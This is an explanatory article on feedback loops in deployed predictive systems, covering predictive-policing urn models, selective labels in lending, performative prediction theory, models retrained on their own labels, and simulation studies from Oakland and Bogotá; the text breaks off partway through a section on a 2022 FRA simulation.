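# Feedback loops in deployed predictive systems: how they are exploited, how they amplify harm and how they are detected

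## How a prediction comes to shape its own data

A predictive system is software that uses records of past cases to estimate something unknown, such as where burglaries will happen next week or whether a borrower will repay. A feedback loop occurs when people act on these estimates and their actions change the data that operators later use to train or judge the system. Such loops are common. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives credit rating, the detection of offensive speech and the screening of job applicants as examples.

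Economists were writing about forecasts that change their own outcomes almost a century ago. In computer science, the subject got its present name in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues called it performative prediction. The term means prediction where deploying the model changes the distribution it predicts, which is the mix of future cases and outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", carries out an act instead of describing one.

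### One turn of the cycle

Patrol forecasting is the standard example. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe the workings of PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities were then using. Analysts start with a log of past incidents, each with a place and a time. PredPol's designers assumed that crimes behave like earthquakes, so that an incident raises the chance of further incidents in the same region for a while. The predicted rate for a region at time t is

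λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the region's background rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, at times tᵢ. The number θ sets how strongly each incident raises the rate, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Training means choosing these numbers to fit the log.

The program then computes a rate for every region, and each day commanders send officers to the regions with the highest rates. (The Dutch police do something similar with a system called CAS, which colours squares of 125 by 125 metres on a map according to risk.) Officers log the crimes they come across, which Ensign and colleagues call discovered incidents. Residents also phone in crimes, wherever the patrols are, and these are called reported incidents. Both kinds go into the log, and the analysts update the model before the next day's patrols.

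Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, residents report 30 in each, and officers discover another 10 wherever they patrol. If old records make district A look worse, the officers go to A. The month's log then shows 40 incidents in A and 30 in B, so retraining on it confirms the old ranking. Without residents' reports, the log would show 10 incidents in A and none in B. As Ensign and colleagues point out, PredPol predicts where incidents will be recorded, which can differ from where crime happens.

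A lender's decisions can affect both the data it collects and whether borrowers repay. The lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and charging risky borrowers a higher rate makes them more likely to default.

In a hospital, a high score for the risk of readmission can prompt staff to arrange follow-up care. If the care works, the patient stays at home and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

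A video platform prominently displays the videos it expects people to watch longest, and this placement increases their watch time. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses this example to separate a video's intrinsic quality from the model's influence on watch time.

### Five places where a decision can feed back

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the stage that the decision affects. In this scheme, a person comes from some population and has real characteristics. Those characteristics give rise to an outcome and to features, which are the measurements the model takes as input. The model turns the features into a prediction, and a decision follows. The decision can then affect every stage except the prediction step, which only applies a fixed formula to a new case.

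| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so new training data come only from native speakers |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The measurements that describe the person | A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default |
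| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | An employer learns how well candidates perform only if it hires them |
| Outcome | The result that the model is meant to predict | A higher interest rate makes a borrower likelier to default |

The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. A recommender that logs how long someone looks at a video changes that person's features, whether or not it changes their interests. Lending can involve all five loops at once, since a refusal may also discourage similar people from applying.

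Some loops have an adversarial variant, in which people respond to the system to change its decisions. When a college publishes its admission rule, an applicant who studies harder and becomes better prepared creates an adversarial individual loop, while one who only takes coaching for the entrance test creates an adversarial feature loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives another example, a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge because high-risk patients receive extra care.

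The 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed contain adversarial examples only for the individual and feature loops, probably because of what fairness researchers have chosen to study. Attackers can also manipulate the training data through poisoning, which means deliberately placing misleading data where a system will learn from it.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

In a reinforcing loop, each round enlarges an initial difference or error. Recommendations tend to create such loops because users click on whatever ranks high. In a balancing loop, acting on a prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely. Traffic forecasts tend to work this way. If everyone leaving a concert takes the road that an app shows as fastest, that road jams.

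Engineers call feedback positive when it amplifies a change and negative when it dampens one, but other writers use the same words to mean good and bad. Pagan and colleagues cite a paper that describes as "negative" a loop that an engineer would call positive, in which prison cuts people off from finance and so increases reoffending.

A reinforcing loop does not always become a runaway loop, which ends at an extreme such as all patrols in one district. Its growth often meets a ceiling, and the system may settle well short of the extreme. A balancing loop may oscillate instead of settling. For example, a navigation app that sends every driver to a side road may send them all back to the main road ten minutes later. Hardt proves that repeated retraining can settle even when the model's influence is strong, provided that outcomes depend partly on something other than the model and that the operator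 penalises large predictions.

### Selective labels

Much of the difficulty with feedback loops comes from unobserved outcomes. Outcomes are called selective labels when they are recorded only for cases where the system's decision allowed them to be observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term in 2017 with bail as their main example, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) returns to it. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

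D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a graduate student while advising a company that wanted to compare a model with its human loan officers. The company could use repayment records to check who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but not when an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because that loan was never made.

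D'Amour derives an exact expression for the size of this blind spot from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In the simplest case, there is one group of officers, nothing else is known about applicants, and wrongly refusing someone counts as equally bad as wrongly approving them. The range of possible differences between the model's error rate and the officers' is then twice as wide as the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would approve. If that share is 10%, the range is 20 percentage points wide. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow it.

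The problem gets worse when the model's own past decisions filter the data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, adapted here to lending. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten are of type −1 and one in ten is of type +1. The lender's model has a single adjustable weight, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. An applicant's score is θ times the type, and the lender approves anyone who scores zero or more.

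With repayment data on everyone, the best-fitting weight is 0, so both types score the same and everyone gets a loan. If the lender instead starts with any positive weight, type −1 scores below zero, and the lender refuses nine applicants in ten, all of whom would have repaid. The new records then cover only type +1, all of whom did repay, and fitting the model to those records pushes the weight all the way to B. At that weight, the model gives type −1 the lowest repayment estimate it can produce.

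Nobody in this example reacts to the model. The applicants stay the same and only the record changes, so a loop can go badly wrong without any performative effect.

### Concept drift and performative drift

If operators notice such problems, they usually notice them as drift. Concept drift is any change over time in the relation a model has learned. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a difference in the joint distribution of features and outcomes between one moment and the next. The paper calls this drift performative if the model's own predictions cause it, and intrinsic if it has any other source.

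A hospital can have both kinds of drift at once. As its population ages, the mix of patients changes for reasons unrelated to any software. Follow-up care for patients with high scores also changes outcomes for people with a given set of features, and that part of the drift is performative.

Ordinary drift detectors look for change in the data, whatever its cause, so they cannot distinguish changes caused by a model's predictions from other changes. The two may need different responses. Retraining makes sense when the population has aged, but retraining a readmission model on patients whom follow-up care has protected could lower the scores of the people who need that care.

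### Loops without retraining, and misleading accuracy

A loop can run without retraining, though retraining is the most visible way to close one. Even if analysts fixed PredPol's μ, θ and ω permanently, the forecast would still change, because each newly logged incident enters the sum and raises the rate for its region. Sampling, individual and feature loops can also run with a model that nobody updates, because its inputs change when people leave, change their minds or acquire a different credit score.

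The model and outcome loops do require someone to reuse the data, but testing counts as reuse. An agency that leaves its model unchanged for five years, but checks it every year against the agency's own records to decide whether to keep it, is still judging the model on data the model helped produce.

Those checks can mislead in either direction. Officers only discover crime where they patrol, which makes a poor forecast look good. The speech recogniser's average accuracy may rise after the people it served worst stop using it.

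In a balancing loop, acting on a prediction makes it less likely to come true, so the model can look less accurate than it is. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them, an example that Kehrenberg and colleagues use throughout their survey. When the help leads a student to graduate, the prediction counts as an error. A model that forecasts death can look more accurate than it is, if doctors withdraw treatment because of the forecast and the death then counts as a correct prediction.

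A fairer measure for patrols would be the share of all crimes that police detect. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models patrols in Baltimore, uses this measure, called "coverage accuracy". The researchers could calculate it because their simulation contains a complete list of crimes, which a real police force does not have.

### Existence, amplification and harm

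Writers on the subject often conflate three separate questions: whether a loop exists, whether it amplifies an error and whether it harms anyone. A loop exists if decisions change the data the system later uses. In the Baltimore simulation, patrols are more concentrated after about a year than on the first day, and the study presents this as an effect of the loop. But crime may be concentrated too, so showing an error requires comparing the patrols with the true crime rates.

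Pagan and colleagues show that a feedback loop can exist without amplification. They simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform recommends an item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5 and retrains as new responses come in. The results depended on which feedback loop they switched on.

With a sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 in 10,000 steps. That group was not underrepresented at the start, so the loop created the imbalance rather than amplifying an existing one. With a feature loop, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New click data from those users gradually corrected the error, which had almost disappeared by 50,000 steps. Both populations were simplified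 simulations whose behaviour the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence of how often either result occurs on a real platform. But the second result shows that a loop doesn't always make bias worse.

The harm a feedback loop causes depends on how the resulting decisions affect people. FRA defines overpolicing as a disproportionate police presence relative to the true crime rate, and lists its harms as stops, searches and intrusions into homes. Underpolicing leaves residents at greater risk of becoming victims. A loop can cause either kind of harm for years by preserving an old disparity, even if it doesn't enlarge it. A strong loop can also be the whole purpose of a system, as when schools predict students' failures so they can try to prevent them.

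Evidence of unequal treatment does not identify its cause. In FRA's survey of the EU, 22% of people who considered themselves part of an ethnic minority said police had stopped them in the previous year, compared with 13% of others. These figures do not measure how much of the gap, if any, comes from forecasting software. Attributing part of it to a forecast requires knowing where the police would have gone without it, because officers who follow habit or last month's crime map also find crime where they look.

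## Proofs of when a loop runs away, settles or corrects itself

Researchers have proved how some feedback loops behave in the long run, but only for systems much simpler than a real police force or bank. One of the simplest of these systems has a police officer who has no prejudices and uses crime records to decide where to patrol.

### One officer and two districts

Ensign and colleagues imagine a precinct with one officer and two districts, A and B. They represent the crime log as an urn, with a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced urns like this in 1923 as a model of contagious disease, where each infection makes the next more likely.

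The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model makes this as easy as possible by assuming that patrols in either district find crime at that district's true rate.

Suppose first that the two crime rates are equal. Patrols should then split evenly, but they usually don't. The long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a Beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting records. With r red and b black balls at the start, the density at x is proportional to x^(r−1) (1−x)^(b−1).

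With one ball of each colour, the curve is flat, so A is as likely to end up with about 5% of patrols as with about 50%. Ensign and colleagues also start the urn with the numbers of past incidents in two Oakland districts, 609 and 379. The first district's share of patrols will then probably settle within about three percentage points of 62%, even if crime in the two districts is identical.

On average, the final share equals the starting share, so the loop tends to preserve the initial difference rather than enlarge it, though luck in the early draws can shift the share either way. After thousands of records, one more ball barely changes the proportions, and the officer never learns that the districts are alike.

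Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If the urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, 10 of every 21 new balls (47.6%) are red. The red share falls, so the officer goes to A less often, and the share falls further. This downward drift is zero only when the red share is 0 or 1. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem from Renlund (2010), *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, to show that the red share goes to 0 with probability 1, so all patrols end up in B whatever the starting records. In Renlund's theorem, the starting records affect the limit only when each colour adds the same number of its own balls and none of the other.

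A gap of one percentage point is therefore enough to produce a runaway loop, but the theorem describes only the limit, and the urn can take a very long time to approach it. Ignoring chance, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. Starting from ten balls of each colour, B would need about 20,000 black balls to receive two-thirds of the patrols, which would take nearly 800 years at one visit a day. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would take about eight months.

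Forgetting old records can speed this up, because each new ball then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory, and based the crime rates on estimates of drug use in Oakland. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending every patrol to the district with more crime.

### Adding residents' reports

Real crime logs also contain reported incidents from both districts. Let w be the weight of discovered incidents in the log and 1 − w the weight of reported ones. Let a and b be the crime rates in A and B, with b larger than a, and assume that residents report crime in proportion to these rates. A's true share of crime is s = a/(a + b). The urn now settles at a single share of patrols for A:

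x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ ), where κ = (1 − w)(a + b) / (w(b − a))

The number κ compares the total weight of reports with the weighted difference in discoveries. When it is large, x is close to s.

If the rates are 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B, A has a third of the crime. With equal weights on discovered and reported incidents, κ = 0.15/0.05 = 3, and A's share of patrols is x = 2 − √3, or 26.8%. Raising the weight on discovered incidents to 0.9 lowers κ to 1/3 and A's share to 8.9%.

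| Weight on discovered incidents | Patrols in A, which has 33.3% of the crime |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 26.8% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% |
| 0.9 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 0% |

The error comes from the discoveries. Suppose the weights are equal and patrols start correctly divided, with a third in A. Reports then add red and black balls in the right ratio, one to two. Discoveries add them in a ratio of one to four, because B has twice as much crime per visit and gets twice as many visits. Overall, only 29% of the new balls are red, so A's share starts to fall.

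Giving any weight to reports prevents the runaway. If crime rates are equal, the urn then settles at an even split whatever the starting records, so the loop corrects its initial error. When the rates differ, it still settles, but at the wrong split.

Ensign and colleagues note that the urn comes close to the truth when nearly all the crime is in one district. This holds in percentage points, but not relative to the smaller district's share of crime. With equal weights, a district with 1% of the crime gets about 0.5% of the patrols, half of what it should.

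The formula also depends on accurate reporting, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. If residents of A reported crimes half as readily as residents of B, A would get 20% of patrols even if the log contained only reports.

### Correcting the log

The urn goes wrong because the number of crimes recorded in a district depends on how often the officer visits as well as how much crime there is. Ensign and colleagues propose a filter that removes the effect of the visits. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if its colour differs from that of the ball that sent the officer to the district. If 90% of the balls are red, the colour for district A, the officer discards 90% of the crimes found in A but only 10% of those found in B.

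If the red share is p, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is p × a × (1 − p), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − p) × b × p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio a to b whatever p is, and the urn settles at the true ratio. Residents' reports need no filter, since patrols don't affect how many arrive.

The filter wastes data. When patrols are split 90 to 10 between two districts with equal crime, it discards 82% of discoveries. Survey statisticians have long used the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which instead keeps every record and weights it by the inverse of its chance of selection. Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a variant of this estimator.

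They tested the filter on PredPol without altering the program. Each simulated day, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of records from two Oakland districts, and they sent the officer to one of the two by a coin toss weighted by its forecasts. They ran 300 simulations, each covering a year. Without the filter, the forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not approach the true ratio. With the filter, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the true ratio.

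The correction depends on the coin toss because the filter works only if every district has some chance of a visit and the analyst knows that chance. A department that always patrols the highest-ranked districts has no discoveries from the others to reweight.

Both the urn and its correction also assume that officers find crime at its true rate and that their presence doesn't deter it. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) drops the deterrence assumption. In its model, police presence at a site lowers both the chance that a burglar strikes there and the rate at which new burglars appear. This creates a balancing loop that the urn lacks. Simulations that relax the urn's assumptions can produce quite different results from the urn's.

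### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the urn model, predictions affect only what the police record. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a framework in which predictions can change the outcomes themselves.

For example, the organisers of a town market might publish a weekly attendance forecast, in thousands, equal to the previous week's attendance. People respond to the forecast, so that actual attendance is 10 + e × the forecast, where e is positive if people like crowds and negative if they avoid them. The next forecast is therefore 10 + e × the last forecast.

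| e | Forecasts after starting from 0 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| 1.1 | 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 | Grows without limit |

The forecast and the attendance agree at the resting point, 10/(1 − e). Each week multiplies the distance from that point by e. With e = 0.5, attendance ends up at twice what it would be if nobody published a forecast, but any error in the first forecast halves every week. With e = 1.1, there is still a resting point, at −100, but the forecasts move away from it. A balancing loop can also fail to settle, as it does with e = −1.1, when the forecasts swing back and forth more widely each week.

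Perdomo and colleagues generalise this to models with many parameters, which they write together as θ. Their main tool is the distribution map, D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model θ. In the market, the map takes a forecast of θ to an attendance of 10 + eθ.

The map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the resulting distribution by at most ε times that distance. The earth mover's distance measures how far the distribution moves. If the two distributions were piles of earth, it would be the smallest average distance the earth would have to be carried to turn one pile into the other. For the market, ε is the absolute value of e.

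The other two quantities describe the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. The loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ, like the inside of a bowl. It is β-smooth if its slope changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data. Repeated retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the previous one produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single model if

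ε < γ/β

The reason is the same as in the market. If two different models each generate data and a successor is fitted to each dataset, the gap between the successors is at most εβ/γ times the gap between the original models. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks the gap to zero. For the squared error in the market example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1.

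The model that remains is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. The operator therefore no longer needs to retrain.

Checking whether a real system meets the condition is harder. Operators choose the loss, so they can work out γ and β, but ε depends on how people respond, and Perdomo and colleagues expect the distribution map to be unknown in general. They also assume that a given model produces the same distribution whenever someone deploys it. This assumption fails when the population ages, and it fails for the urn, where today's patrols depend on everything in the log. The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. The version for finite samples needs a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each record, so with dozens of measurements it needs far more records than any real dataset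 holds.

### When retraining never settles

Perdomo and colleagues show that each part of the condition is necessary, because retraining can fail if any one is dropped. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the operator has no guarantee of convergence when any part does not hold. Retraining may still converge, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Decisions that change abruptly at a threshold are probably the most common violation in practice. Suppose a school predicts the chance that a group of similar students will graduate and helps them if the prediction is below one half. They all graduate with help, and none do without it. If the school predicts 0, it helps the students and they all graduate, so retraining on that year's data gives a prediction of 1. The next year's students then get no help and none graduate, which returns the prediction to 0. The predictions alternate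 forever, and no stable prediction exists. An arbitrarily small change in the prediction around one half can move the outcome from one extreme to the other, so no finite ε satisfies the condition.

If outcomes respond to a forecast without sudden jumps and stay within fixed limits, at least one possible forecast would come true if published, for the same reason that an unbroken line from one side of a diagonal to the other has to cross it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument in the 1950s. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, credit them with starting a revolution in economic theory that statistics and machine learning largely missed.

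Institutions routinely use cut-offs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where an earlier analysis found that the likelihood of graduation jumps at the score below which students qualify for help. They note that the usual sensitivity assumption excludes such cases in medicine and education.

Selective labels cause a different failure. In the lending example from Valdrighi and colleagues, applicants never react to the model. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, ε would be zero and retraining would converge after one round. But because the lender has records only of approved loans, retraining runs to an extreme.

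Farina and Perdomo avoid the sensitivity assumption by accepting a mixture of models as a solution, rather than requiring one stable model. They keep all the models trained so far and pick one at random for each use. They prove that this mixture becomes stable as the number of rounds grows, however people respond, provided that the training method has "no regret". A method has no regret if its average loss over time comes to be no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on the data from all rounds so far, rather than just the latest, has this property for strongly convex losses.

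In the school example, retraining on the whole history gives predictions of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, which approach one half. But the graduation rate still flips between 0 and 1, so the later predictions are off by about one half every year. The mixture of predictions is stable only because no fixed prediction would have done better on average against the same outcomes. The result rules out endless retraining but does not make the predictions accurate.

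Randomising may be the only practical way to reach stability when people respond strongly. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once ε exceeds γ/β by a fixed margin. The problem is then in the same class as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Finding a stable mixture of models can still take many rounds, which is a serious problem when each round lasts a school year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs exponentially fewer deployments than earlier methods and, like them, makes no continuity assumption.

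### Stable models that predict badly

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but a different model might predict the data it produces more accurately. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define a model's performative risk as its average loss on the distribution it produces. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk, and it is often not stable.

Their biased-coin example can be restated in terms of lending. If predictions had no effect, one half of borrowers would default at a rate of 60% and the other half at 40%. The lender predicts a default rate of 50% plus θ for the first group and 50% minus θ for the second, and each prediction shifts the group's actual rate by θ/5 in the same direction. The stable value of θ is 12.5 percentage points, at which the lender predicts that 62.5% of the riskier group will default and 62.5% do.

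At the optimal value of 16.7 points, the lender predicts a default rate of 66.7% for the riskier group, whose actual rate rises to 63.3%. The prediction overstates the risk, but the average squared error still falls slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333, because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. The riskier borrowers are worse off under the optimal model. Neither solution accounts for borrowers' welfare, and in medicine a model can remain accurate while its use harms patients.

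The difference is small here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that it can be arbitrarily large. A version of their example has one parameter, θ, between −10 and 10. The data consist of a single value z, which always equals 0.7θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For any given z, the best choice is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.7 and the model settles at 0. Substituting 0.7θ for z gives a performative risk of −0.2θ², which is 0 at the stable model and lower everywhere else. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model available, even though it meets the convergence condition (ε is 0.7, which is less than γ/β = 1).

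Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how fast the loss can change with the data. In this example the limit is 14, but the optimal models, at the ends of the range, are 10 away from the stable model, so the limit rules out no model in the range.

Miller and colleagues suggest that, instead of retraining until nothing changes, operators should first estimate how different models would change the data and then choose the model with the lowest performative risk. They show that this search is well behaved if ε is below γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and the responses to different models combine in a suitably regular way. For some families of response, it can be well behaved however strong the effect is. To make the estimate, an operator has to try out different models and watch what people do, and if the assumed form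 of the response is wrong, the choice of model may be wrong too.

### Models that learn from their own labels

In another kind of loop, a model's outputs directly become training data. An image tagger may label photographs that people post online, and its developer may later collect the labelled photographs to train the next version. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) proves a limit on how much bias this can add.

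One example starts with photographs of women who are either nurses or doctors, with nothing in the image to show which. Two-thirds of the existing labels say "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every new photograph "nurse", and if it labels as many photographs as there were at the start, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time makes more mistakes on individual photographs but keeps the share at 67%.

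Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the bias of its models stays within some small δ of the bias in their training data. (An earlier version of the paper called a similar property consistent calibration.) Bias here means any chosen statistic, such as the share of people labelled female. In each round, people add m new labels and the current model adds k, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. The bias of the model, compared with the original human labels, then never exceeds

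δ × (m + k)/m

This follows from a short calculation. If the training data have an excess bias of B, the model has at most B + δ. A new batch contains m human labels, which have no excess, and k model labels, so its average excess is at most k(B + δ)/(m + k). This bound equals B when B = kδ/m, and the limit on the model's own excess is then δ(m + k)/m. That limit is 2δ if models write half of the new labels and 5δ if they write 80%. Without any new human labels, there is no limit.

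The human labels, like residents' reports in the urn, add information that the loop has not influenced. An officer who patrols in proportion to the log behaves like the random labeller, yet the loop still runs away when crime rates are unequal. The proof does not cover this case because Taori and Hashimoto assume that every new photograph gets a label and that the model has no influence on which photographs people take, whereas the officer learns nothing about the district that goes unvisited.

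Their three experiments tested the limit on neural networks, estimating δ from the first model in each case.

- In the first, half of the images showed dogs, and a classifier retrained for 90 rounds. Its share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models wrote 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they wrote half. Both were within the limit. Average accuracy improved as the dataset grew, by 1.6 and 2.4 points.
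- The second used photographs of activities in which most of the people were labelled female. The human labels were 70% female, but the first model already predicted 90%, so δ was large and the limit soon reached 100%, where it is useless. After 16 rounds the predictions were 97% female with 80% model labels and 95% with half. For activities in which most people were male, the predictions became more male.
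- In the third, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences, some of them toxic, and models wrote 80% of the new training text. When it picked words partly at random, its output stayed 14.5% toxic. When it searched for the likeliest completion, a method called beam search, toxicity fell to 11.5%, further from the 23% in the human text. Beam search also made the text repetitive. The average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7, against 0.1 in the human text, and this exceeded the predicted limit.

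Beam search doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the failure in the third experiment doesn't contradict the theorem. But the failure shows that the first model's error can be a poor guide to later rounds. The theorem requires a δ that covers every possible training distribution and doesn't grow as the data accumulate, while the experiments measured δ on only one distribution.

Taori and Hashimoto also tried overfitting as a remedy. They trained the beam-search model for five times as many steps, so that it followed its training examples too closely. Classifiers that fit their training data perfectly tend to reproduce the proportions in those data, and the overfitted model seemed to do the same. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent, and the share that the model had memorised rose from 11% to 25%.

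Real training data breaks several of the proof's assumptions. What people write about and photograph changes over time, and people choose which model outputs to post. The proof also assumes that the share of model-written labels stays constant. If that share rises to 95%, the limit becomes 20δ, or 20 percentage points for a model with an error of one percentage point. Many models may also learn from one another's outputs. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) follows such effects over generations of models and describes how one model's mistakes and biases become part of the "ground truth" for later ones.

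## Policing simulations and why their results differ

Simulations can include the real maps, crime records and patrol rules that the urn model leaves out, but they depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, such as the chance that a passing patrol notices a crime. Researchers have chosen very different numbers, and two of the simulations contain no feedback loop. The results conflict on how fast a loop grows, which neighbourhoods it affects and whether it needs biased records to start.

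### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) started much of this research with a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California. To measure bias in police records, they needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police. They built a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics and combined it with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a city map. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents, around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

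Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for each day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly the same. For people of other races, the rate was 1.5 times the rate for white residents. This test had no feedback loop, because the algorithm's recommendations never changed the records.

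A separate simulation tested for a feedback loop. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, the simulation added 20% to the crimes observed there, and the algorithm used the enlarged log for its next forecasts. The ratio of predicted crime in flagged squares to predicted crime elsewhere became higher than it was with the original records.

The 20% was an assumption, and it limited the loop's effect. Even a square that the algorithm flagged every day would end up with only 20% more recorded crime than in the original log, far less than the 200-fold difference in arrests. Nearly all of the racial disparity therefore came from the police records. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), makes this easy to miss because it presents the racial pattern as a demonstration of the loop.

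### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Vendors replied that the Oakland simulation did not resemble their products. PredPol said that it used neither drug offences nor arrests. Azavea, which created the rival program HunchLab, said that its data on property and violent crime came from victims' reports. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova recount these objections in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021) and test whether relying on victims' reports avoids the problem. Few outsiders could check the products because the companies had not released their raw data, as the news site The Markup (2021) pointed out.

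Akpinar and colleagues chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they reported it to the police, and publishes results for 19 districts. In the first half of 2014, depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime.

Differences in reporting rates can reverse the ranking of two districts. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime and 13% of those victims reported it, or about 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them reported it, or about 3.6 reports per 100 residents. Kennedy would therefore look more dangerous in the police log, even though its residents were less likely to be victims.

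Akpinar and colleagues used these rates to simulate six years of crime, then fitted a model similar to PredPol's to about four years of the data. On each of 189 further days, the model picked the 50 one-kilometre-wide map squares with the highest predicted crime. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

When the log contained every crime, the model picked about the right number of squares in each district. With only reported crimes in the log, it picked 20.4% of the right number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where only 15% of victims went to the police, a square needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy for the model to pick it.

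This simulation does not include patrols, so it has no feedback loop. The error comes from unequal crime reporting, and it would persist but not grow for as long as that inequality lasted. Knowing each district's reporting rate only partly solves the problem. Akpinar and colleagues found that dividing each prediction by that rate does not necessarily recover the true pattern of crime from square to square.

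It is hard to predict which residents would be worse off in another city, because the US research that Akpinar and colleagues review shows no consistent relation between a neighbourhood's disadvantage and how readily its residents report crime. One study found the highest reporting rate, 44%, for assaults in which both attacker and victim were Black.

### How a model can amplify chance differences

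FRA simulated patrols, detection and reporting together in 2022. Its simulations hold the true distribution of crime, its visibility and the reporting rates constant, so that only the distribution of patrols changes. They assume that police record a third of all crimes, and that a patrol visit makes police five times as likely to detect a crime. In the standard setting, residents report 20% of crimes, a figure based on German and Spanish surveys. FRA did not base the fivefold increase on surveys, but fixed it to make the results easier to interpret.

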